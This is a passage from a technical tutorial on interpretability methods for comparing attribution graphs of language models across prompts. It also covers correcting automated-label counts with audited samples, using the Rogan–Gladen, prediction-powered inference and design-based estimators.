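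Selecting labels by score has the same effect. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically annotates attribution graphs whose nodes are individual neurons. It generates several candidate descriptions for each supernode, scores them by a form of simulation, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If five candidates are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.12 too high on average. On eight supernodes from the capitals task, the automated descriptions of output effects averaged 0.81, compared with 0.65 for human descriptions. Selection could explain part of that gap if the human descriptions weren't also the best of several attempts. For descriptions of inputs, the two averages were almost the same.

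Researchers can also select among analyses, sometimes without realising it. By choosing only among the models and prompt wordings they tested, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of hypotheses with no true effect. Circuit analysis allows many such choices even without label errors. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), two defensible analyses of the same model on the same task led to different claims about 73% of the time. The most common claim, from 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from early layers, and the next, from 28%, was that it came from late layers. A study based on labels also requires choosing an explainer, its instructions and a matching rule. A researcher who settles on these after seeing the pooled result will tend to report too large an effect.

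## Comparing graphs without relying on labels

A researcher can avoid many of these errors by matching graphs on something other than the wording of labels. Each alternative supports a narrower claim than a label seems to, and with most of them, the researcher still needs a label or a person reading examples to interpret a match.

| Match on | What it needs | What it can support | Where a label returns |
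|---|---|---|---|
| Feature index | One dictionary for all graphs | The same unit is active on both prompts | Saying what the unit represents |
| Edges of the whole circuit | One model | Some prompts use more similar routes than others | Explaining what separates the groups |
| Small wiring patterns | Graphs built and pruned alike | The graphs have a similar shape | Any statement about content |
| Inputs and effects | Nodes that appear on the same prompts | The nodes do similar work on those prompts | Naming the groups |
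| Responses to designed prompts | A list of expected concepts | A graph has features that respond to a given concept | The choice of concepts, and the names |

### The same feature index

Even when features match by index, a researcher must decide how to combine a feature's appearances across many prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) offers one way. To find the features behind a fact, the tool edits some of Gemma-2-2B's weights so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, builds a graph before and after the edit with the same dictionary, and ranks the features that changed.

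A single wording of the prompt can bring in features that have little to do with the fact, so the tool can also pool over m rewordings. For each wording, it adds up a feature's scores across token positions and divides by that prompt's median. It drops any feature that became more active on some wordings and less active on others. Then it takes a power mean:

pooled score = [(1/m) · Σ Φ(p)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

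where Φ(p) is the feature's score on wording p. Friedman and Song use ρ = ½ for a score they call "breadth" and ρ = 2 for one they call "peak". The scores below are invented.

| | Four wordings | Ordinary mean | Breadth (ρ = ½) | Peak (ρ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature B | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |

The ordinary mean can't separate the two features. Breadth ranks A well above B, and peak ranks B above A. Breadth better suits a claim that a feature recurs, but a researcher should choose ρ before seeing the rankings. Friedman and Song released this pooling step without evaluating it.

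Their other experiments show why comparing indices requires a baseline. Across 500 edits, 94% of the features in the edited graphs counted as new, and 27% of the features in the original graphs counted as gone. Friedman and Song then measured how far activations moved on prompts about other facts, which the edit shouldn't affect, and kept only the changes that exceeded nearly all of that movement. The shares fell to 14% and 3%. Graphs for two different prompts will probably differ even more, so a list of the features they don't share means little without a baseline.

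Recurring features can mislead too. Feature 7269 of layer 18 ranked near the top in 4 of 25 edits, all involving French facts. It promotes French word fragments and fires on text about Paris. Feature 12622 of layer 7 ranked near the top in 12 edits on unrelated subjects, and its examples have no clear pattern. Friedman and Song suspect that it reflects the editing method, because it sits where the edit changes the model. A simple count would make it look more important than the French feature. To tell the two apart, Friedman and Song read each feature's examples and promoted tokens, the same evidence an explainer would use.

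*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports that the best predictors of a classifier's score appeared in graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, but how common they are depends on how often a random feature appears. If that were 4% of graphs, the best predictors would appear in 24% to 84%. Choosing features by how well they predict the score also accounts for some of the difference, because a feature that is rarely active can't predict much.

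Such a count can hide what the individual features detect. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it fired almost equally on positive and negative text, so it probably detects the kind of text rather than the sentiment. Another feature was in the graphs of 71 prompts that required reasoning and none that required only recall. Index matching could hardly produce a clearer difference, but this one may come from how the reasoning questions are worded, because the feature fires on choices such as "formal or casual".

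Intervening on features can test a difference between two sets of feature indices without using any labels. For each prompt, the study built one graph for the classifier's score and one for the next token, then removed the features that appeared in only one of them. On toxicity prompts in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the classifier's graph lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the next-token graph changed the next token every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features found only in the classifier's graph changed the next token in a quarter of cases.

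Index matching requires a shared dictionary, but sharing one isn't always enough. Friedman and Song measured how much of the influence from prompt to answer passed through the dictionary's features. After an edit to one fact, this share fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact and barely moved on prompts about others, so the dictionary described the model less well where the model had changed. Using one dictionary to compare a model before and after further training should cause the same problem, and probably a larger one, because training changes much more than one fact.

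### The edges of the whole circuit

A researcher can also compare whole prompts to find which ones the model handles in similar ways. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with circuits that need no dictionary. Their nodes are the model's own components, mainly attention heads. Each edge records that one component caused a later head to attend to a particular token, and the direction in activation space that carried the information.

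The prompts are sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The distance between two prompts' circuits is one minus the Jaccard index of their sets of edges. If each circuit has 150 edges and they share 100, the distance is 1 − 100/200, or 0.5. A standard clustering method then groups the prompts by these distances.

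In GPT-2 small, the prompts split into two groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they split into many smaller groups according to wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then". The two models' circuits can't be matched directly, because an edge in GPT-2 has no counterpart in Pythia. But the prompts are the same for both models, so the way they group within each model can be compared.

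Franco and colleagues chose the prompts from templates, so they could check the groups against a known answer. They also compared the information reaching a late head in GPT-2 that copies the correct name to the output. In typical circuits from the two groups, this information pointed in partly opposite directions. This is evidence, obtained without labels, of a real difference in mechanism.

Automated labels are still used to explain what separates the groups. A language model described each edge, using a method adapted from Paulo and colleagues. When the correct name comes second, several heads mark it with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the labels describe vaguer structural cues. The typical label had an accuracy of 0.70 in GPT-2, 0.65 in Pythia and 0.60 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. An edge counted as interpretable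 if a statistical test showed that its label fit the edge's own examples better than random text, which was true of 63%, 50% and 31% of edges respectively. The grouping is therefore better supported than the explanation of what separates the groups, especially in the larger Gemma-2-2B.

In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts grouped first by template and then by language. The average distance between two languages' circuits also rose with the linguistic distance between the languages, with correlations of 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive. The four languages give only six pairs, and even if those pairs were independent, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.83 would run from about 0.06 to 0.98.

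Grouping prompts first matters because a pooled circuit can hide the fact that it combines two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrate this by mixing two tasks that Llama 3.1 8B handles differently. One is addition. The other, called entity binding, has prompts that place a key in one box and a rose in another, then ask what one of the boxes contains. They averaged each edge's importance over the prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. To test the resulting circuit, they measured its faithfulness:

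f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the model with no part of the circuit working normally. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
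| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28% from both. Someone who saw only the bottom row might still conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks. A graph made by merging many attribution graphs could pass a similar test because it also combines edges from different circuits.

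The problem also arises within a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did. The faithfulness of one circuit, found on prompts that asked about the first item in a list, fell from 0.93 to 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth.

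Edge overlap in these results also barely distinguished pairs that transferred in both directions from pairs that transferred in only one. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for the first group, 0.55 for the second and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction. Even when two prompts share most of their edges, the few that differ can determine the answer.

Rai and colleagues propose scoring every edge separately for each prompt, clustering the prompts by those scores, and then looking for a circuit in each cluster. The clustering doesn't require knowing which variant a prompt belongs to. They treat the clusters as hypotheses and test them by how well each cluster's circuit works on different prompts. In their experiments, the clusters' circuits differed in this way. This helps identify possible differences in mechanism but doesn't establish how many mechanisms there are.

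### Small wiring patterns

Motif counting ignores even which components a graph contains. A motif is a small pattern of connections that occurs more often than chance would predict. Biologists developed the idea for gene networks. Three nodes can connect in 16 ways if each edge has a direction. One of these is the feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B. Lindsey and colleagues had already noticed such loops in their graphs for Haiku.

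To decide whether a pattern is unusually common, a program rewires the graph at random many times while keeping each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges. Then it computes

Z = (count in the real graph − average count in the random graphs) / standard deviation in the random graphs

Larger graphs tend to have larger Z-scores. Dividing each of the 16 scores by the square root of the sum of their squares gives a profile that can be compared across graphs of different sizes.

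One informal, unreviewed analysis applied this method to 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia. Feedforward loops were more common than expected in every graph, with an average Z of 25.7. The loop's score had a correlation of 0.86 with the number of edges before scaling and close to zero afterwards. The profiles also changed little with the dictionary. Index matching can't compare graphs from a per-layer transcoder with graphs from a cross-layer one, but for the 21 prompts that had both, the profiles had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

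The random graphs may not have been a fair baseline, however. The analysis also found that patterns with edges running both ways between two nodes were much rarer than expected, with Z-scores around −15. Attribution graphs can't contain such pairs of edges, because influence only runs forward. The random graphs were supposed to exclude them too, but these scores are possible only if some random graphs contained them. Part of the excess of feedforward loops may therefore arise simply because all edges run forward in the real graphs but not in all the random ones.

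Even with a better baseline, motifs would reveal little about what a model is doing. The average profiles for all nine kinds of task were very similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.90. The Dallas graph and the graph for a dangerous request that the model refused both contained many feedforward loops. Eleven of the 16 patterns varied in strength between kinds of task, but the categories were rough and the samples small. A motif profile may help identify unusually shaped graphs, or check whether two sets of graphs differ too much in shape for other comparisons to be fair.

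### What drives a node and what it changes

ADAG, the pipeline of Arora and colleagues, groups nodes by what they do before giving them any description. For each prompt, it computes two lists of numbers for every neuron in the graph. The first gives the contribution of each input token to the neuron's activation, and the second gives the neuron's contribution to the score of each likely next token. The program then compares two neurons by the cosine similarity of their lists:

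a = max(0, cos(inputs of i, inputs of j))

b = max(0, cos(effects of i, effects of j))

S(i, j) = average of 2ab / (a + b) over the prompts where both neurons appear

The fraction is the harmonic mean of a and b, which is low if either is low. Suppose "Dallas" drives two neurons in nearly the same way, so a is 0.9, but the neurons' effects on the output have little in common, so b is 0.1. The ordinary mean would be 0.5, while the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one neuron promotes what the other suppresses, b is 0 and so is the similarity.

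A clustering algorithm uses these similarities to sort the neurons into as many groups as the researcher chooses. On the capitals prompts, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under simpler clustering methods. A group containing such pairs would be hard to test, because suppressing it would push the answer in both directions at once.

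The method has an important gap for pooled claims because it sets the similarity of two neurons to zero if they never appear on the same prompt. The neurons that represent Texas for Dallas and those that represent California for Oakland may never share a graph, in which case their similarity would be zero even though they play the same role. They could still end up in one group through other neurons that are similar to both.

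After the grouping, two language models write the labels. One describes the tokens that drive each group, and the other describes the group's effects. To compare these with human descriptions, Arora and colleagues used eight groups that people had already made for the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. A single expert described each group. A simulator then predicted the contributions from each description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual contributions.

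| Group | Inputs, human | Inputs, machine | Effects, human | Effects, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Average of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

Each machine description was the best of 20 by the same score that the table reports. If chance alone gave the scores a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the best of 20 could produce roughly the whole gap for effects. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions of effects and predicted the contributions from them, so the test may favour its own phrasing. For inputs, the machine also had 20 attempts but only matched the expert. These scores come from one circuit and one person, so they are weak evidence that machines describe effects better than people do.

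Interventions are stronger evidence for the groups than the descriptions are. Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas prompt. Silencing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut that to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. When Arora and colleagues silenced "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" instead.

They also studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give harmful medical advice. Silencing a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, and the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Silencing another group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", stopped the harmful answers entirely. Arora and colleagues concluded that this second group probably handles following instructions in general. The group did affect the model's behaviour, but its label would have misled anyone who used it to match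 this graph with others.

### Designed prompts and entity swaps

Probe prompting decides in advance which concepts to look for and tests how features respond to them. The method is the subject of Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes five short texts, including "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". A program records where each feature from the graph fires in these texts, then applies fixed rules in order:

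1. If a feature nearly always peaks on one content word, it takes that word as its name, as in "Texas".
2. If it peaks on function words such as "is" or "the" and isn't in an early layer, it takes the name of a content word within seven tokens, as in "Say (Austin)".
3. If its activity is spread widely over the texts, it gets a name such as "(capital) related".
4. Most remaining features take the name of the content word on which they fire most strongly.

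The second rule covers features that an explainer could easily mistake for grammar features. Feature 74108 of layer 20 fires only on "is" in the Dallas prompt. In the other texts it also fires on "as" and "the", and its activation is strongest just before "capital", so the program names it "Say (capital)". Features with the same name and type form a supernode.

These names are still labels, but they don't vary with an explainer's choice of words. Two features that peak on "Texas" will both be called "Texas", rather than "US state" in one graph and "Texas (state)" in another. But the names can be misleading. One feature that responds to Rhode Island was named "Island", which a program could match with a feature for any other island.

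To test the names, Birardi and Paulo swap one entity for another. To swap Dallas for Detroit, they would suppress the features named after Dallas, its state or its state capital, and amplify the corresponding features for Detroit. The swap succeeds if Gemma's continuation then contains the start of "Lansing". With one city for each of the 50 states, there are 2,450 ordered pairs (50 × 49).

The control repeats each swap with the same number of random features in each layer, taken from outside all the supernodes for relevant concepts. This rules out the possibility that changing so many features in those layers would have produced the new answer anyway. Random features usually influence the output less than named ones, so a second control uses the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence as the named ones. On swaps that made Dallas the target, the named features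 succeeded for 40 of 49 starting states, the influential ones for at most 6 and the random ones for none. Supernodes that people had made for the Dallas graph succeeded for 38.

| Domain | Pairs | Best combination for each pair | Best single combination | All three groups | Matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 31.5% | 0.7% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
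| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 23.5% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 1.1% |

The headline success rate for states, 72.8%, counts a pair as a success if any of several attempts works. Birardi and Paulo try all seven combinations of the city, state and capital features, and if none works at the usual strength, they try other strengths. With the state and capital features for every pair, at one strength, the rate is 43.6%, though that combination is the best of the seven in hindsight. With all three groups, the rate is 31.5%.

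The random control also gets several attempts, but with only three sets of features and a search over strengths. With seven sets, its rate might rise from 0.7% to about 1.6%, still far below every figure for named features. The result for states is therefore strong evidence that the names identify features that can redirect the answer, but much weaker evidence that a given set of names will do so on the first attempt.

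The evidence for paintings is weaker. The 18.9% rate is 17 of 90 pairs, and at least one of those is doubtful. In a swap from Seurat's *La Grande Jatte* to Monet's *Water Lilies*, "Claude" reached a probability of only about 6% while "Georges" remained dominant. Some of the failures may occur because the answers in this domain are painters' first names, which have many other associations.

A swap can fail even when the names are good. Gemma rarely switched to the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska, whatever the starting state. Birardi and Paulo think the model gives these capitals a low probability to begin with. Someone who used swap rates to compare the quality of names between two groups of places could easily be measuring how likely the model was to produce each group's capitals before the swap.

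But some failures do show that a feature's name is too broad. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the researchers amplified the features named after Oculus and expected Gemma to produce the first name of the company's founder, Palmer Luckey. Gemma instead wrote about the Rift, the company's headset. The features apparently represented the headset, although their name suggested the company.

The June 2026 version of the paper reports 44,596 swaps, about 2% fewer than the 45,596 in the earlier version. The success rates above are shares of entity pairs, not of all runs.

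Details of the procedure may matter more. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds by hand on trial graphs and haven't tested how much the groups change when the thresholds do. The rules rely on a list of 87 English function words, and a French prompt produced incoherent results until they added French function words. Friedman and Song, who adapted the method, report that the released code lacks a stability filter that the paper describes. Anyone who compares graphs from two research teams should therefore check that both used the same code, not just the same published rules.

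### Choosing a method for the capitals prompts

Suppose we still want to know whether Gemma goes through an intermediate place as often for foreign countries as for American states. Index matching can show whether the same "say a capital" features are active in both groups, but not whether Germany has the same role in one graph as Texas has in another. Clustering can show whether Gemma uses different routes for the two groups of prompts, including routes nobody expected. A difference could also come from something trivial, such as the phrase "the country containing", so the wording would need to vary within each group.

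Probe prompting comes closest to answering the question, because the researcher can look for "Texas" and "Germany" by name and then test them with swaps. But the researcher still decides that both are the intermediate place, by sorting the names into cities, places and capitals before any swap. Such sorting is easy for capitals and much harder for a poem or a legal argument, where a concept nobody thought to test won't appear in the results.

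It is also slow. Building one graph, measuring the responses and forming the groups takes 14 to 24 minutes on one graphics processor, so a hundred prompts would take roughly 23 to 40 hours, not counting any swaps.

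## Auditing a sample and correcting the estimate

Some comparisons can't do without labels, because they cover too many graphs for probe prompting or involve concepts that nobody listed in advance. A researcher can then check a random sample of graphs by hand and use the results to correct the count:

1. Write down the claim, the prompts it covers, and the matching rule that turns a graph's labels into a yes or a no.
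2. Apply the rule to every graph and keep the answers fixed.
3. Draw a random sample of graphs from each group, including graphs in which the rule found nothing.
4. Have someone judge whether the claim is true of each sampled graph, without seeing the automated labels or the rule's answer.
5. Compare the two sets of answers to estimate sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) for each group.
6. Correct each group's share, and compute an interval that includes the uncertainty from the audit.

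The researcher settles the rule before the audit because the same audit can't be used both to improve the rule and to measure its error rate. If the audit turns up a missed Texas feature labelled "Lone Star" and the researcher adds that phrase to the rule, the error rate falls on the audited graphs, but probably by more than it does on the rest. Measuring the revised rule's error rate therefore requires a new sample.

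The auditor also has to judge the same thing that is being counted. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies a language model that checks conversations with transaction agents, measured sensitivity for patterns of failure but needed it for single turns of conversation, so its corrected figures are only rough illustrations. For a count of graphs, the auditor has to give a yes or a no for each graph rather than a score for each label.

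The sample should include graphs without a hit because nothing else can reveal misses. In one batch in *Catching One in Five*, the automated check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No formula could have recovered those defects from the check's output. In the capitals study, Patel and colleagues looked closely only at the graphs without a match, so they could have overlooked false matches instead.

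Hiding the labels prevents the auditor from simply agreeing with them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) showed the human labeller the automated verdict on the form, and acknowledges that this biases answers towards that verdict. An auditor who sees the name "Texas" above six features about the American South is probably more likely to choose it than one who has to name the features without seeing a label.

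### What the audit counts as true

An audit needs a reference standard, a way to decide what is really in a graph. The standard can be based on new texts that activate the features, interventions, or expert reading, depending on the claim being tested.

To check a claim that graphs contain a feature for some concept, the judge can read passages that activate the feature, leaving out those the explainer saw, and decide whether they share the concept. Some of the passages should activate the feature about as strongly as the prompt does, since labels often fit weak activations worse. But the judge can't tell from these passages what the feature does in a particular graph, and so wouldn't discover that the label "capital (economics)" doesn't fit the Dallas prompt.

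Showing that the model uses the concept requires interventions, such as the entity swaps used in probe prompting. A swap can fail because the new answer was already improbable or because other features compensated for the suppressed ones, and it can succeed even if some of the features have nothing to do with Texas. If auditors use the labels to choose which features to change, they can catch false hits but not misses.

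Experts can weigh the texts, the promoted tokens and the edges together, but they still make mistakes, as Ameisen and colleagues did with their addition features. They can also fill in "Texas" from a prompt about Dallas as easily as an explainer can. One safeguard is to mix features from several graphs and have the expert sort them before seeing any prompt. The expert can then read the prompts, to catch cases like "capital", and record the answers from before and after.

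Expert reading is also slow. Fully annotating one graph takes one to two hours, so 200 graphs would take 200 to 400 hours. Answering a single yes-or-no question should take less time, and judges can reuse their notes when a feature recurs. A reasonable compromise is to have experts read fresh texts for the whole sample and to run interventions on a random subset.

Two people should judge at least some of the graphs independently. Suppose that, out of 200 graphs, both find the concept in 8, neither finds it in 186, and they disagree about 6. They agree on 97% of all the graphs, but on only 8 of the 14 in which at least one of them found the concept. Raw agreement is nearly always high for rare concepts. Even two judges who each picked 5% of the graphs at random would agree on about 90% of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.71 for the 200 graphs above if the disagreements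 split evenly. A third judge can settle the six disputed graphs, but a careful paper would also give the share of graphs containing the concept with all six counted as absent (4%) and as present (7%).

Two judges can agree and both be wrong, for instance if both infer Texas from the prompt. None of the corrections below removes errors in the reference standard. If a judge never misses the concept but wrongly finds it in 2% of the graphs that lack it, a true share of 5% becomes 6.9% in the audit and in every estimate based on it. Epidemiologists often have no perfect test either, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* introduces methods for working without one.

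### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Label errors turn a true share p into a reported share q = Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p). Solving for p gives an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose that the rule finds a concept in 14% of 1,000 graphs, and that an audit of 200 further graphs from the same population gives these results:

| | Rule finds it | Rule doesn't | Total |
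|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Concept absent | 19 | 171 | 190 |

Sensitivity is 9/10 and specificity is 171/190, so both are 0.9. The corrected share is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or 5%.

The result depends heavily on specificity. With sensitivity still at 0.9, the same 14% gives:

| Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | −2.7%, read as zero |
| 0.90 | 5% |
| 0.96 | 11.6% |

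An audit could easily fail to rule out any of these. If only 50 of the audited graphs had lacked the concept, and the rule had rejected 45 of them, the 95% interval for specificity would run from about 0.79 to 0.96. With the 190 in the example, it runs from about 0.85 to 0.94, and that uncertainty alone allows a corrected share anywhere from zero to roughly 9%. Sensitivity is estimated from only ten graphs and could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.98, but this moves the corrected share only between 8% and 4.5%. For a rare concept, most of the auditing effort should therefore go into measuring false hits.

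Common concepts have a different problem. Few graphs lack them, so specificity has to be estimated from a small number of examples. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, which checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue, estimated the specificity for one catalogue from three labelled titles. Three of the four corrected values fell below zero. An audit of the capitals study would face the same difficulty, since nearly every graph seems to contain the intermediate place. With only 100 graphs, auditing them all and reporting that count would be simpler.

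The interval needs to include uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several published intervals treat both as known. Rogan and Gladen's own interval includes this uncertainty, but it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

A bootstrap is a practical alternative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses one to estimate how many pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers are similar. Each of 10,000 rounds resamples the papers, redraws sensitivity and specificity at random around their estimates (61 of 70 and 91 of 94), and applies the formula. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This method fails when the audit is tiny. If the audit has only three graphs that lack the concept and the rule rejects all three,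 estimated specificity is 1, every redraw is also 1, and the interval leaves out the main source of uncertainty.

A negative corrected value usually means that false hits could account for everything the rule found. Researchers can treat it as zero but should also report the negative number, because replacing only the negative values with zero biases an average over several groups upwards.

### A separate audit for each group

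In the earlier example with states and countries, the true share was 30% in both groups. The reported shares were 30.5% for states and 21.5% for countries because sensitivity was 0.9 for states and 0.6 for countries (specificity was 0.95 for both). Correcting each share with its own group's error rates gives 30% for both. Correcting both with the average sensitivity of 0.75 gives 36% and 24%, which widens the false gap from 9 points to 13.

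Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real data. A language model judged two other models' answers to biology questions, and the true difference in their accuracy was 4.8 points. Using one set of error rates for both models gave an estimated difference of −33 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. The estimate had the wrong sign, and the sign looked certain because the interval excluded zero. With separate error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53.

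The correction worked poorly because the judge was barely better than chance on one model's answers. The judge's Youden's J (Se + Sp − 1) was 0.09 for that model and 0.38 for the other. J is the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group and the difference between them. But a small difference doesn't prove that using the same error rates for both groups is safe. On mathematics questions, the judge's J didn't differ clearly between the models, yet the shared correction produced an estimate of −8.9 points for a true gap of 0.3.

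### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach estimates the average error directly, without separating misses from false hits. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a small set of trusted labels with a large set of predictions, while assuming nothing about how the predictions go wrong. For a share, the basic estimate is

p = q_unaudited − (q_audited − p_audited)

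where q is the share of graphs in which the rule finds the concept and p_audited is the share in which the auditor does. The bracket is the rule's average error. In the example, this gives 14% − (14% − 5%), or 5%. The audited graphs must be a random sample from the same population as the others.

The method works for any kind of label error, but it can be less precise than ignoring the labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the variance of each estimator. With 1,000 unaudited and 200 audited graphs, and Se and Sp at 0.9, the formulas give these standard errors, in percentage points:

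| Estimate | True share 5% | True share 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Basic prediction-powered | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 1.4 | 2.4 |

For the rare concept, estimating the share from the audit alone is better than using the basic method with the labels of all 1,000 graphs. The rule is wrong about 10% of graphs, while only 5% contain the concept, so the audit estimates the average error less precisely than it estimates the share itself. When the true share is 50%, errors are much less common than the concept, and the labels help.

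Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the labels a weight, λ:

p = p_audited + λ · (q_unaudited − q_audited)

At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the audit, and at λ = 1 it is the basic method. The weight that minimises the variance is estimated from the data, and in the example it is about 0.26. If the rule had found the concept in 15% of the unaudited graphs instead of 14%, the basic estimate would have risen from 5% to 6%, but the tuned one only to about 5.3%.

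For yes-or-no labels, a simple calculation gives the same number. The 1,200 graphs would then have 178 hits. The audit suggests that 9 in 28 of these are real, or about 57. Of the 1,022 graphs without a hit, about 1 in 172 contains the concept, which adds about 6. The total is 63 graphs, or 5.3%. Chen and colleagues show that in large samples no estimator has a lower variance than this one unless it makes further assumptions.

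The gain is still modest for a rare concept. The 1,000 labelled graphs add about as much precision as auditing 53 more graphs would. At a true share of 50%, they add about as much as auditing 229 more. Anyone planning a study can do this calculation first, using error rates from a pilot. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides an R package that takes sensitivity and specificity and returns the sample sizes needed.

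Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on several hundred human judgements of answers from pairs of language models, using 10% of the judgements as the audit. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and covered the true value about as often as they should. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost uninformative. For some pairs, the uncorrected intervals never covered the true value.

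Tuning also adds error, because the weight has to be estimated from the same small audit. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tuned estimate beats the audit alone only if the labels correlate well enough with the truth. For normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of graphs audited. This threshold is 0.07 for 200 graphs and 0.24 for 20. The formula for yes-or-no data is more complicated. Rare concepts are a further problem, because an audit of 20 graphs has a 36% chance of containing no example of a concept with a true share of 5%.

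Using the same graphs to choose λ and to compute the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues describe a remedy called cross-fitting, which splits the audit in half, chooses λ on one half, applies that λ to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results.

### Auditing some graphs more heavily than others

When hits are rare, a simple random sample spends most of the audit on graphs without one. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method called design-based supervised learning that allows unequal sampling, provided that the researcher knows each graph's chance of selection and that this chance is never zero. A program first predicts from the labels how likely each graph is to contain the concept, and then computes a corrected value:

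corrected value = g + (R/π) · (Y − g)

Here g is the prediction, R is 1 if the graph is in the audit and 0 otherwise, π is the graph's chance of being selected for the audit, and Y is the auditor's answer. To avoid circularity, the program makes each graph's prediction from audited graphs in other parts of the data. The average of the corrected values estimates the true share.

Suppose that 168 of 1,200 graphs have a hit, and the researcher audits 100 of those and 100 of the other 1,032. For graphs with a hit, g is about 0.32 and 1/π is 1.68. An unaudited graph in this group gets the value 0.32, an audited graph that contains the concept gets 1.46, and an audited graph that doesn't gets −0.22. These values are meaningless for individual graphs, but their average is correct. The standard error is about 1.0 point, compared with 1.4 for the tuned method on a simple random sample of the same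 size.

The weak point of this design is the graphs without a hit. Each one in the audit represents about ten, so finding one miss raises the estimate by 0.9 points. More than half of such audits would find no misses. Finding none among 100 graphs is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, or 31 of the 1,032 graphs, but the usual formula would treat misses as impossible. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports a related problem with adaptive sampling, where a program chooses which items to audit as it goes. The intervals covered the true value far less often than intended on a dataset of rare events with a small labelling budget.

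Corrected values can also be the outcome in a regression, for example to test whether a given node appears more often in graphs for longer prompts. Egami and colleagues focus on outcomes, so their method doesn't directly cover regressions where the label is the explanatory variable, such as a test of whether the model answers correctly more often when the node is present.

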